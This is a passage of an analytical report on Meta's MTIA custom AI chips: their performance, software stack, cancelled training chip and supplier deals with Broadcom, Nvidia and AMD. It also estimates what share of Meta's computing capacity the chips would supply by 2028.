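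Most published results are for the ranking chips, and Meta's own engineers produced them. Coburn and colleagues compared MTIA 200 with an unnamed GPU on nine models in production. Its performance per watt ranged from 0.8 to 1.21 times the GPU's and was almost exactly equal on average. On four of the nine models the GPU did more work for the same electricity. MTIA 200 saved Meta money but generally not power, a limitation for a company that struggles to get enough electricity for its sites.

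The chip's results in live use were 5–90% better than in offline tests, partly because Meta keeps spare capacity for peaks in demand and small chips waste less when they are underused. After six months of experience, Meta cut the power it reserved for each rack by nearly 40%, freeing capacity for more equipment on the same site. A server with 24 MTIA 200 chips performed about as well as one with eight GPUs.

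The results for MTIA 300 concern communication more than calculation. In an August engineering post, Meta (2026) reported that when training a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, 40 of the chips spent 3.9 times less time on communication than an equivalent GPU cluster. This gain is large but applies to only one part of the job, so if communication took 30% of the training time on GPUs, the whole job would become about 22% shorter.

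Bland and colleagues found that chips within a rack exchanged data at up to 940 gigabytes per second, close to the theoretical limit of 1,000. Across 128 chips in eight racks, one common type of exchange reached 838 gigabytes per second, although the links between racks carry only 200 gigabytes per second per chip. The software achieves this by sending as little data as possible between racks and distributing that data over the faster links inside each one. When the chips exchanged data during a large matrix multiplication, the multiplication slowed by only about 0.5%. Meta says that GPUs can lose over 20% in that situation.

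Bland and colleagues write that Nvidia's H100 tends to beat MTIA 300 on small messages, while MTIA 300 does notably better with messages above 16 megabytes or with 16 or more chips. Running a chatbot involves many small, urgent messages, so MTIA 300's advantage in training ranking models doesn't necessarily carry over. The team has developed faster routes for such traffic, with delays below six microseconds, partly to prepare for the later chips. The H100 is also a weak benchmark for a 2026 chip because it is older than Blackwell.

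Meta made a more modest overall claim in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that MTIA 300 is on par with GPUs at a competitive cost, with a speed-up of over 1.8 times in the two main passes of training. The speed-up presumably applies to particular models or parts of the calculation, because a general gain of that size would be far more than parity.

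Meta presented specifications for MTIA 400 at the same conference, including a slightly higher memory bandwidth of 9.4 terabytes per second. Peak figures like these show what the hardware could do under ideal conditions. A comparison of how many chatbot answers an MTIA 400 and a Blackwell GPU produce per second under the same load would be much better evidence of whether Meta can replace the GPU with its own chip.

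### Getting existing software to run

Nvidia's hold on its customers comes largely from software, where Meta has an unusual advantage because PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, originated there. Engineers describe a model in PyTorch, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip that will run it. Meta designed the software for its MTIA chips around PyTorch and says its engineers can run models on them without special rewrites. Meta can therefore serve the same model on GPUs and MTIA at once. It split live traffic between GPUs and MTIA 200 and found comparable quality on measures that included advertising revenue.

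Getting a model to run on a chip is easier than making it run fast, because much of the speed depends on kernels, short low-level routines that each perform one operation on a particular chip. Nvidia's CUDA includes many ready-made kernels, but a new chip starts with none. Meta's engineers can write them in Triton, a language that was first used for GPUs and that Meta has extended for its own hardware. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) concludes that such a flexible language can bridge the gap between PyTorch and custom chips, but acknowledges that these chips create new difficulties for programmers.

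Coburn and colleagues report that moving one of Meta's five leading recommendation models to MTIA 200 took eight months from the first test to launch. The model's performance per dollar started at half that of the GPU version and ended well above it. Engineers had to merge operations, reorder jobs and replace standard routines with custom ones, while their colleagues kept changing the model and made it more than six times as demanding. This much manual work makes sense for a model that earns a large share of Meta's advertising revenue, but not for the company's many smaller models.

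Meta uses automated tools to choose and write kernels for its chips. One tool chooses among versions of a kernel by looking up similar cases in a database. This cut selection time by a factor of up to 1,000, and the chosen kernels ran within 5% of the speed of those found by exhaustive search. Another uses AI to write new ones. *KernelEvolve* (2025) explains that language models are trained on many public documents about GPUs but almost none about MTIA, whose design is proprietary, so the system gives the model Meta's internal documentation while it works. If this proves reliable, releasing a new chip every six months becomes much more practical, because Meta would not have to wait for a small group of specialists to write the kernels.

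To run chatbots on its MTIA chips, Meta has adapted vLLM, a popular open-source program that manages requests to a language model. Meta's plug-in replaces important operations in vLLM with versions for those chips and keeps the rest of the program.

### The training chip that Meta dropped

According to Çıtak, The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had abandoned its most advanced training chip after design problems and would turn to a simpler version. The abandoned chip was code-named Olympus, according to Tech Brew (2026). The Financial Times had already reported technical difficulties with Meta's next training chips, and in January the analyst Jeff Pu had said Meta was scaling back its custom chip programme in favour of AMD.

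In a later SemiAnalysis article, *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026) say that Meta cancelled Olympus because its packaging and system design were too ambitious and the software was far from ready. They write that Olympus was to use technology from Rivos, a chip start-up that Meta had bought for more than $2.5 billion. Rivos had a design closer to a GPU, which runs many small threads of a program side by side. Programmers find this easier to work with than MTIA's approach of applying one instruction to a long row of numbers. Ma and colleagues also report that some suppliers now give priority to Amazon's or Google's chips because Meta has cancelled designs too often. Their article is sharply critical of Meta's managers and draws partly on former employees, so its account of motives deserves more caution than its technical details.

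On Broadcom's earnings call in early March, Hock Tan said that, contrary to analysts' reports, the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well", and added: "We're shipping now." Tan would know, because his company supplied the chips and he still sat on Meta's board, but he also had reason to reassure his investors. His statement is compatible with the loss of Olympus, since Meta can drop one chip and continue with the others. The roadmap that Meta published about a week later supports both accounts, because it includes four MTIA chips but not Olympus.

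Meta still plans to develop processors to train future AI models, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on 4 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Her only indication of timing, in Molla's account, was the word "eventually". Ma and colleagues expect Meta to keep its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600. They report that the design for Phoebe, a new project using Rivos technology, should go to the foundry in 2028, though some people at Meta think it too could be cancelled. Even without another delay, Phoebe is unlikely to be available in large numbers before 2029. Until then, Meta will have to train its largest language models mainly on other companies' chips.

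### Iris, Arke and Astrid

News reports since July have used code names for the chips, which makes it hard to match them to the roadmap. Production of a chip called Iris was due to start in September 2026, according to an internal memo seen by Reuters and reported in The News International's *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (2026). In September, The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) named two more, Arke and Astrid. It described Arke as the third generation and linked it to MTIA 450, as did Darth Sahara's *Meta развернёт собственные ИИ-чипы MTIA 450 в дата-центрах* (2026).

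If Arke is the third of the four chips on the roadmap, Iris should be the second (MTIA 400) and Astrid the fourth (MTIA 500). The dates fit this order. MTIA 300 was already in production in March, so it can't be Iris, and MTIA 400 had just completed its lab tests.

| Code name | Model | Latest reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | MTIA 400 (inferred) | Production from September 2026 |
| Arke | MTIA 450 (reported) | In testing in September 2026, in data centres in the first half of 2027 |
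| Astrid | MTIA 500 (inferred) | In data centres by the end of 2027 |

Tan's September forecast of three generations by the end of 2027 is consistent with this order. But production in September leaves Meta little time to deploy MTIA 400 in 2026 as planned, because the chips still have to be packaged, tested and installed. The target for Arke, "the first half of 2027", is also looser than the "early 2027" of the March roadmap, which could mean a delay of a few months or just more cautious wording. The chips come roughly six to nine months apart, somewhat slower than the pace Meta advertises.

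The gigawatt that Meta ordered in connection with the April deal is probably for MTIA 500. Broadcom will start delivering it in the second half of 2027, when Arke should already be in service and Astrid is next in line. Broadcom also says it has a 2-nanometre chip, which suggests a late generation, since ServeTheHome reports that the computing part of MTIA 300 uses a 3-nanometre process. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Meta could keep buying MTIA 450 through 2027, especially if MTIA 500 is late, and Tan has spread the larger total of three gigawatts over three generations. On a six-month cycle, MTIA 600 would arrive in 2028 and could make up some of the later deliveries.

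MTIA 450 and 500 are both mainly for generative inference, so whichever one Meta receives should give it an alternative to Nvidia for running chatbots. The order is riskier than one for more ranking chips would have been, because Meta placed it before any MTIA chip had served a large language model at scale.

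## Is Broadcom the main chip partner of Google, Meta and Amazon?

Meta relied partly on Broadcom's record with other customers when it placed that order. Broadcom is the main chip partner of Google and Meta, although Google now has other suppliers. It is not Amazon's main chip partner, though it is often described that way. Amazon designs its Trainium chips in its own unit, Annapurna Labs, with outside help mainly from two smaller companies, Alchip of Taiwan and Marvell of the United States.

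### What Broadcom adds to a customer's design

Large cloud companies control the system architecture and software even when they rely on Broadcom for the silicon, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Lands Major Meta AI Silicon Win With Multi-Generation MTIA Deal* (2026). Broadcom handles the physical layout and adds circuits that few companies can design well.

The best known of these circuits is the SerDes, short for serialiser/deserialiser. Data travels inside a chip along thousands of parallel wires, but only a limited number of connections fit around the edge. A SerDes combines the data into one fast stream, and another SerDes at the far end separates it again. Broadcom's can send 200 billion bits per second down each lane. A chip that exchanges 1,000 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, the limit for MTIA 300, would need 40 lanes. At these speeds copper distorts the signal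 so much that the receiver has to reconstruct it, and engineers must rework the circuit for each new manufacturing process. A company that makes chips only for itself would struggle to justify a team for this, whereas Broadcom can spread the cost over several customers and its own network switches.

On the September earnings call, Hock Tan also listed links between pieces of silicon, memory integration, and advanced packaging, according to StatementDog's transcript. He claimed that Broadcom had consistently brought TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else, without redoing a flawed design. If true, this matters a great deal to Meta, because one redesign can take longer than the six months Meta allows between chips. But Tan was promoting his own company and gave no development times.

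Besides managing the supply chain, Broadcom plans to make some of its own substrates in Singapore starting in its 2027 fiscal year. Substrates are the base layers that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board.

Broadcom also sells network switches, including to companies whose processors it doesn't help design. Its Tomahawk 6 can forward about 100 trillion bits per second. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said in September that even customers without an XPU, Broadcom's term for a custom AI processor, were using the switch. A company can therefore spend heavily with Broadcom without involving it in the design of an AI chip, which may be one reason for the confusion about Amazon.

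### What customers pay for

Broadcom makes most of its money from these programmes by selling finished chips, although Meta also pays it for design and engineering. In the quarter it reported in September, custom chips made up 73% of its AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, and networking made up the rest. The price of a custom chip includes high-bandwidth memory that Broadcom buys from other companies, so some of this revenue goes to the memory makers.

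Custom chips are less profitable for Broadcom than networking. In June, Kirsten Spears, then its chief financial officer, described the margins on AI networking as "very rich" and those on custom chips as lower, according to MarketBeat. The semiconductor division's gross margin fell from about 70% to 67% over the following quarter. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in October. Buyers of custom chips therefore seem to pay a smaller markup than buyers of GPUs, but they also have to pay for their own designers and software.

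Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt is uncertain. On the company's September call, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein pointed out that its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 imply only $11 billion to $12 billion. Tan replied that some of the planned capacity might not be running within those two fiscal years. Later on the call, he put the figure at $20 billion to $30 billion, well above the rule of thumb that investors had used in June. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes him as expecting to ship $350 billion of AI chips over the two years. At his price range, that would pay for about 12 to 17 gigawatts, but customers want about 30. Either customers will receive only around half of what they have planned by then, or his price range is too high. If the range is right, Meta's first gigawatt will cost at least $20 billion.

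### Google and its growing list of suppliers

Google's first TPU dates from 2015, according to a CNBC article reprinted by Ubirata Online (2026). Broadcom now delivers the seventh generation, Ironwood, in high volume and has begun shipping an eighth-generation chip, the TPU 8i. Tan says the 8i matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though he gave no measurements on the call.

On 6 April 2026, eight days before the Meta announcement, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a regulatory filing. Under a long-term agreement, it will develop and supply future generations of Google's TPU chips. Under a separate supply assurance agreement, it will provide networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031". Reuters applied the 2031 date to the chips too, but in the filing the date directly follows the mention of networking and other components. The TPU agreement may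 well run as long, though the filing's wording leaves this unclear.

Google committed to spend a certain amount, and Tan did not claim that it had promised Broadcom a share of its TPUs. He expects Broadcom to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year for several years. Google can therefore honour the agreement and still give additional work to other companies, as it already does.

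The most important of these companies is MediaTek, a Taiwanese firm best known for smartphone chips. According to *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* (Peddie, 2026), it designed the piece of silicon that handles SerDes communication in Ironwood. So Broadcom is not the only company that can supply Google with the fast connections Tan counts among Broadcom's main advantages. In the eighth generation, Google has split the work by chip, with Broadcom on the 8i, for inference, and MediaTek on the 8t, presumably for training. Tan told investors that the 8i was shipping first even though work on the 8t had started earlier. This is some evidence that Broadcom is faster, but a training chip may be harder to finish.

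MediaTek is still a much smaller supplier, but it is growing quickly. Its 2026 target for all custom data-centre chips is $2.5 billion, a small fraction of what Broadcom expects from TPUs alone. Insider Monkey's *MediaTek Wants 20% of Custom AI Chips* reports that on 31 July the company raised its target to 15–20% of a custom-chip market that it expects to reach $80 billion in 2027. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*, also describes an increase. Peddie gives 10–15% in December, which is probably the older target. At 15–20%, MediaTek would earn $12 billion to $16 billion, and much of that would have to come from Google.

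Google may divide later TPU generations among more companies. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google's growing list of partners has led the industry to ask whether Broadcom and MediaTek will lose orders. Marvell may also have won a custom networking chip for a version of the TPU, to be made by Intel, according to *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026). In November, *TPU成雲端AI晶片市場二把手 聯發科拚上位ASIC獨家供應商* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described MediaTek as trying to become an exclusive supplier. MediaTek could become the exclusive supplier for one version of the TPU, but hardly for the whole family while Google's agreement with Broadcom is in force.

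### Anthropic's 3.5 or 5 gigawatts

Broadcom also supplies TPUs to Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Tan identified Anthropic as the customer that had ordered $10 billion of them. Google, another Broadcom customer, designed the chips and agreed to the sales.

The companies' April agreement expands this arrangement, but Broadcom has given two figures for its size. In the filing of 6 April, it wrote that Anthropic would have access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom, starting in 2027. In June, Tan said that an April agreement gave Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts", also starting in 2027. Both statements concern the next generation of TPUs and almost certainly describe the same expansion, so adding the figures to get 8.5 gigawatts would count most of it twice.

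The filing describes the 3.5 gigawatts as "part of" a larger amount that Anthropic had committed to. Most likely, the larger amount is 5 gigawatts and Anthropic will get the other 1.5 through a different channel, such as Google's cloud. Anthropic may instead have increased its order between April and June, but Tan attributed all 5 gigawatts to the April agreement. The gigawatt that Anthropic is already receiving in 2026 can't explain the difference, because Tan counted it separately.

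In September, Tan included all 5 gigawatts in Broadcom's plans for 2027 and added 10 more for 2028. Broadcom therefore seems to expect to supply the chips no matter which company Anthropic pays for access. But according to the filing, Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity is conditional, so the sales are not guaranteed.

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot easily pay for so much equipment in advance. In June, Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts for the two AI companies by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion pays for one gigawatt for Anthropic. Outside investors provide the money, but Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's future value. Its new chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, called such guarantees "modest". But Jack Adair, an analyst at Melius, noted that Broadcom had reported a maximum exposure of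 about $29 billion on the first deal, and Thuener confirmed that the figure still stood. Broadcom takes no comparable risk with Meta, because Meta is one of the four other customers that Tan says can pay for their own chips.

### Amazon's partners are Alchip and Marvell

Amazon's Annapurna Labs does more of the work itself than Broadcom's customers do. Amazon has traditionally relied on it for custom chip design, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*, and Amazon describes the server built around Trainium3 as "a vertically integrated system". The unit has also become more independent. In December 2025, a reorganisation moved it out of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, into a group that reports directly to chief executive Andy Jassy (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*).

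Marvell had a leading role in the earlier chips. The Next Platform's *Trainium* describes how it sells packaging and input/output technology to companies that want to design their own processors, so its business resembles Broadcom's on a smaller scale. In December 2024, Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) named it among the companies involved in Trainium2's rapid expansion.

Amazon's main partner for Trainium3 is probably Alchip. Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, reports that Marvell supplied Trainium2 but that Amazon gave most of Trainium3 to Alchip. It points out that Marvell expected its custom-chip business to grow by just over 20% while Amazon was raising its total investment by about 50%, which suggests that Amazon was not fully satisfied with Marvell. The slow growth could have other causes, but losing most of a large programme would explain it.

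Marvell's account was more optimistic. In mid-2025, its chief executive, Matt Murphy, told investors that production of a customer's next chip should start in 2026 and that Marvell was helping to define the one after it. The Next Platform's *Marvell Is Saved By The AI Boom, But Every Deal Is Tough* (2025) identified the chips as Trainium3 and Trainium4. Both accounts can be true if Marvell kept a small part of Trainium3. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) still thought AWS was the largest buyer of Marvell's custom processors, but Amazon can be very important to Marvell without depending on it to the same degree. More recently, DIGITIMES's *誰與Google、聯發科爭鋒ASIC？* (2026) linked Alchip to Amazon's plan to sell Trainium to outside buyers.

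Broadcom does not appear in any of these accounts. Tan names Broadcom's main customers on earnings calls and does not mention Amazon, and *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI. Broadcom has two unnamed custom-chip customers, and Amazon could in principle be one of them, but Tan expected their first shipments only in late 2026. Amazon has already deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips across three generations, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, so Broadcom cannot have been the main partner for those chips.

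Amazon's next-generation chip, Trainium4, will use Nvidia's NVLink Fusion technology, which lets other companies' processors join the same high-speed network as Nvidia's GPUs, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Amazon will thus depend on Nvidia for part of its alternative to Nvidia's system. But Amazon's apparent move from Marvell to Alchip suggests that a company with a strong design team can change partners between generations. Meta would probably find this harder, because its chips contain more of its partner's technology.

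### Meta's place among Broadcom's customers

Broadcom is Meta's main partner for MTIA, but Meta is far from Broadcom's largest customer. The table lists the deployments Tan described in June and September.

| Customer | Chip | Planned deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, 10 GW in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |
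| Meta | MTIA | 3 GW in total through 2028 |
| Google | TPU | Tens of billions of dollars a year, no gigawatts given |
| Two unnamed companies | Not disclosed | Orders of $6 billion by June, deliveries from late 2026 |

Tan accepted Rasgon's total of about 30 gigawatts of demand for 2027 and 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than 21 gigawatts and Meta for about three. That leaves less than six for Google and the two unnamed customers, which seems low for Google, so Rasgon's total may be too small. On these figures, Meta accounts for at most a tenth of the demand, so it could not count on special treatment if Broadcom ran short of chips.

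Jalapeño is the most useful precedent for Meta because OpenAI designed it to run large language models. It is OpenAI's first custom chip, and Tan says OpenAI began work on it only two or three years ago. Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the summer of 2026. According to Tan, it beats Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at inference, at half the cost of a GPU. These are a seller's claims, and Blackwell is no longer Nvidia's newest generation. Still, Broadcom has taken one customer's first language-model chip into production, so it is more likely to be able to do the same with Meta's. A successor to Jalapeño is almost ready to go to the foundry, and a third generation is in development. OpenAI's overall agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts by 2029.

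Broadcom had three custom-chip customers in September 2025 and five by that December, and in June 2026 Tan spoke of six. He says this is about as many as he wants, and joked in September that he was glad to have only six when so many parts were scarce.

### Who can use the chips

Google and Amazon rent their chips to customers through their clouds, while Meta uses its MTIA chips only for its own services. For example, Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium2 chips, well over half of the about 1.4 million Trainium chips Amazon has deployed. OpenAI has also agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of a $50 billion deal.

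| Company | Chip | Outside design partners | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Mainly Broadcom, also MediaTek | Google, its cloud customers and outside buyers |
| Amazon | Trainium | Mainly Marvell for Trainium2, mainly Alchip for Trainium3 | Amazon and its cloud customers, outside buyers from 2027 |
| Meta | MTIA | Mainly Broadcom | Meta |

Amazon now wants to sell its chips as well as rent them out. Xie and colleagues report that Jassy has confirmed outside sales of Trainium3 will begin in 2027, and DIGITIMES expects Amazon to sell complete racks, as Google does. Xie and colleagues also found that Trainium3 delivered better inference performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. Buyers can therefore compare Amazon's chip with a GPU before they commit to it, whereas nobody outside Meta can test MTIA this way.

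Outside customers also make a custom chip less risky for its owner. They help pay for the design, and if Google or Amazon needs less computing than it expected, it can rent the spare chips to someone else. Meta has no outside customers for MTIA, so it would have to leave surplus chips idle or find other work for them. But it can design the chip entirely around its own models, without having to support customers' software or keep old features working for them. A chip used only in-house suits ranking better than chatbots, because chatbot use is harder to predict.

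### Broadcom's share of custom chips

Borecraft's May 2026 blog post *Marvell wants the XPU socket and everything attached to it* estimates Broadcom's share of the custom-chip market at roughly 60–70%, with Marvell second. The post was drafted with the help of AI, so the estimate needs checking against the companies' own figures.

Those figures point to a higher share of revenue. Broadcom expected $58 billion of AI revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. If custom chips make up 60–73% of that, as they did in the two middle quarters, they would bring in $35 billion to $42 billion. Marvell had $1.5 billion of revenue from custom AI processors in its own 2026 fiscal year and expected it to grow by at least 20%, according to The Next Platform's *Custom Compute Engine Biz Growing More Than Marvell Ever Hoped*. Adding MediaTek's target of $2.5 billion brings the two competitors to about $4 billion. Even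 if Alchip and all the others sold another $5 billion, which is an assumption, Broadcom would still have about 80% of the market.

Broadcom's share of revenue overstates its share of the design work. Its sales include expensive memory, while some of MediaTek's work on Ironwood is licensed as a design, without a chip sale. The revenue total also excludes Annapurna's work, because Amazon does not pay an outside company for it. Broadcom could therefore plausibly do 60–70% of the design work while receiving roughly 80% of the revenue.

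MediaTek aims to sell $12 billion to $16 billion of custom chips in 2027, and estimates that the entire market will be about $80 billion. But if custom chips bring in 70% of the $115 billion of AI revenue that Tan forecasts for that year, Broadcom alone will sell about $80 billion of them. MediaTek must be using a narrower definition of the market or underestimating its size. Even if MediaTek reached its goal, Broadcom would sell at least five times as much.

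## How much of Meta's computing would come from these chips?

If Broadcom delivers everything it expects to, its chips would provide roughly 10–20% of Meta's computing capacity at the end of 2028, most likely about 14%. The gigawatt Meta has actually ordered would provide about 5%. Both estimates depend heavily on how fast Meta's capacity grows, because it is also buying GPUs on a very large scale.

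### What else Meta has agreed to buy

On 17 February 2026, two months before the Broadcom announcement, Meta agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) describes millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and a similar number of Grace central processors, but Bloomberg and TechSpot also include Blackwell chips. Their account is more plausible, since Rubin was not yet available and Meta needed chips in 2026. The agreement also covers Nvidia's Ethernet switches, so Broadcom will not be the only supplier for Meta's networks.

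Neither company published an exact number of GPUs. "Millions" means at least two million, which would need about 4 GW if each GPU used two kilowatts of data-centre power. They would cost $60 billion to $80 billion at the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's Jensen Huang once quoted for a Blackwell GPU. TechSpot reports a value of tens of billions of dollars, so the number is probably not far above two million.

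Meta's agreement with AMD followed a week later. It covers up to 6 GW of GPUs, twice what Broadcom expects to deliver by the end of 2028. Fortune (2026) put the deal's potential value at $100 billion. ICT Business reports that shipments for the first gigawatt were due to start in the second half of 2026, with a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 design. The other five gigawatts are a maximum, so actual deliveries could be lower.

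AMD gave Meta an unusual incentive to reach that ceiling. It issued a warrant that gives Meta the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That is about 10% of the company, according to *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (Velazquez, 2026). The first part of the warrant vests when AMD has shipped one gigawatt, and the rest vests as Meta's purchases grow to six gigawatts. Vesting also depends on other conditions, including AMD's share price reaching set thresholds and Meta meeting technical and commercial milestones. The warrant expires in February 2031.

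If AMD's shares stood at $200, the full warrant would be worth $32 billion, or over $5 billion for each gigawatt. Meta would have a strong reason to buy its next gigawatt of chips from AMD, even for work that MTIA chips could do. The warrant makes AMD a more effective hedge against Nvidia, but also a stronger competitor to MTIA.

AMD may even compete for the work that MTIA does best. In July, *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) described a reported version of AMD's MI400 for recommendation systems, with 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the usual amount. MTIA 300, Meta's own chip for training such systems, has 216 gigabytes. Cutting the memory could greatly reduce the AMD chip's cost but would make it less versatile. If the report is right, either Meta cannot get enough MTIA chips for ranking or it wants a second supplier for that work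 too.

Meta also committed to new custom chips from Arm, a British company best known for the processor designs in most smartphones, according to the CNBC report on Ubirata Online. The report gives no quantity. Given Arm's business, the chips are probably central processors, which would compete with Nvidia's Grace but would not change Meta's need for GPUs.

| Supplier | Announced in 2026 | Amount | Firmness |
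|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 17 February | "Millions" of processors over several years, plus networking | Agreed, but exact number unpublished |
| AMD | 24 February | Up to 6 GW of GPUs | First gigawatt scheduled, the rest a ceiling |
| Arm | By mid-April | Custom chips | No amount published |
| Broadcom | 14 April | 3 GW of MTIA by the end of 2028 | 1 GW ordered, the rest expected |

Meta calls this mix of chips a portfolio. Velazquez describes Meta Compute, the company's infrastructure programme, as "focused on diversifying Meta's partnerships and technology stack". By quantity alone, AMD accounts for more of that diversification.

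### The 14-gigawatt target

Meta has not published a target for its total computing capacity. The 14 GW figure comes from an internal memo that Reuters reviewed in July 2026. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis) reports that Meta planned to reach 7 GW by the end of 2026 and 14 GW in 2027. The company had added 1 GW in the first half of 2026 and expected to add 2.5 GW in the second, which Reuters first reported as 5.5 GW and later corrected. These figures imply that Meta started the year with 3.5 GW and planned to double its capacity twice in two years. Meta declined to comment.

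Under the plan, Meta would have to add 7 GW in 2027, seven times as much as in the first half of 2026.

Meta's capital spending is rising. In October it forecast capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In its July results, the lower end was $130 billion (Meta, 2026). Meta spent about $51 billion in the first half of the year and $34.9 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the fourth. Even the lower figure would be 40% more than it spent in the third quarter.

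That may still not be enough for 14 GW. If $140 billion pays for the 3.5 GW that Meta is adding in 2026, each gigawatt costs about $40 billion, including buildings and power equipment. Seven more gigawatts would cost $280 billion. Gerut cites forecasts that the technology industry's capital spending will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate, it would reach about $213 billion, enough for a little over 5 GW. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because some of the money spent in 2026 pays for sites that will open in 2027.

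The 14 GW will come from Meta's own data centres and from computing rented from hyperscalers and neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI computing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Custom AI Chip Timeline Just Got More Interesting*. Renting spreads the cost over several years, but the provider usually chooses the chips. Neoclouds mostly offer Nvidia GPUs, while a hyperscaler might offer its own chips. Neither is likely to run MTIA, so the more computing Meta rents, the lower MTIA's share of the total.

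### From gigawatts to a share

One gigawatt is about 7% of 14 GW, and three gigawatts are about 21%, but neither is likely to be the chips' actual share of Meta's computing. Broadcom won't start delivering the 1 GW order until the second half of 2027, so much of it may arrive after Meta is due to reach 14 GW. Broadcom expects to reach 3 GW at the end of 2028, and by then Meta's total will have grown again.

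The table gives MTIA's share at the end of 2028 for four rates of growth after 2027. The middle column shows the share if a third of the expected chips arrive late.

| Meta's total at the end of 2028 | 1 GW of MTIA (ordered) | 2 GW of MTIA (some late) | 3 GW of MTIA (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GW (no growth in 2028) | 7% | 14% | 21% |
| 17.5 GW (adds 3.5 GW, as in 2026) | 6% | 11% | 17% |
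| 21 GW (adds 7 GW, as planned for 2027) | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 28 GW (doubles again) | 4% | 7% | 11% |

The 21 GW case seems most likely. Another doubling would cost far more than Meta has ever spent in a year, and a complete halt is hard to imagine while it has so many sites under construction. TechSpot counts 31 data centres in Meta's plans, 27 of them in the United States.

Late deliveries are a real possibility given MTIA's history. More recently, the memo reported that testing of Iris, the chip due for production in September 2026, took only six weeks and found no major issues. But Iris is probably MTIA 400, and its smooth test reveals little about MTIA 500, which has a different chiplet layout.

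Broadcom and Meta may also measure gigawatts differently, and neither has published a definition that would settle the question. If Broadcom counts only the chips and Meta counts whole data centres, which draw about twice as much power, 3 GW of MTIA would take up about 6 GW of Meta's total, and every percentage in the table would double. If Broadcom counts whole data centres and Meta counts only the chips, every percentage would halve. This uncertainty is as large as the uncertainty about Meta's growth.

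Meta's total probably includes ordinary servers too, since the memo refers to overall computing power. These servers store photos, deliver messages and do other work that doesn't need AI chips. If they used a fifth of the 21 GW, 3 GW of MTIA would be about 18% of the capacity left for AI.

### The MTIA chips Meta already has

The hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips that Meta already had in production by March 2026 hardly change the estimate, because they use little power. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) gives power ratings of 90 watts for MTIA 200 and 800 watts for MTIA 300. Even 900,000 MTIA 200 chips would draw only 81 megawatts, or about 160 with the rest of the data centre. That would be less than 4% of the 4.5 GW that Meta had in mid-2026. If 100,000 of the chips were MTIA 300s instead, the share would be about 7%.

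By the end of 2028, these older chips would add only about one percentage point to MTIA's share. The chips Broadcom delivers from late 2026, ahead of the 1 GW order, could add more, but Hock Tan seems to include them in his 3 GW figure.

Meta's spending also indicates how much smaller MTIA's role is than Nvidia's. In February 2026, Bloomberg estimated that Meta accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's revenue was about $57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so Meta's share would have been roughly $5 billion. In all of 2025, Meta paid Broadcom $2.3 billion, which covered networking components as well as custom chips. The comparison exaggerates the gap in useful computing because Nvidia charges a higher margin, but Nvidia was clearly the far larger supplier.

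Epoch AI's independent count cannot supply MTIA's share, because it leaves those chips out.

### Which work runs on which chips

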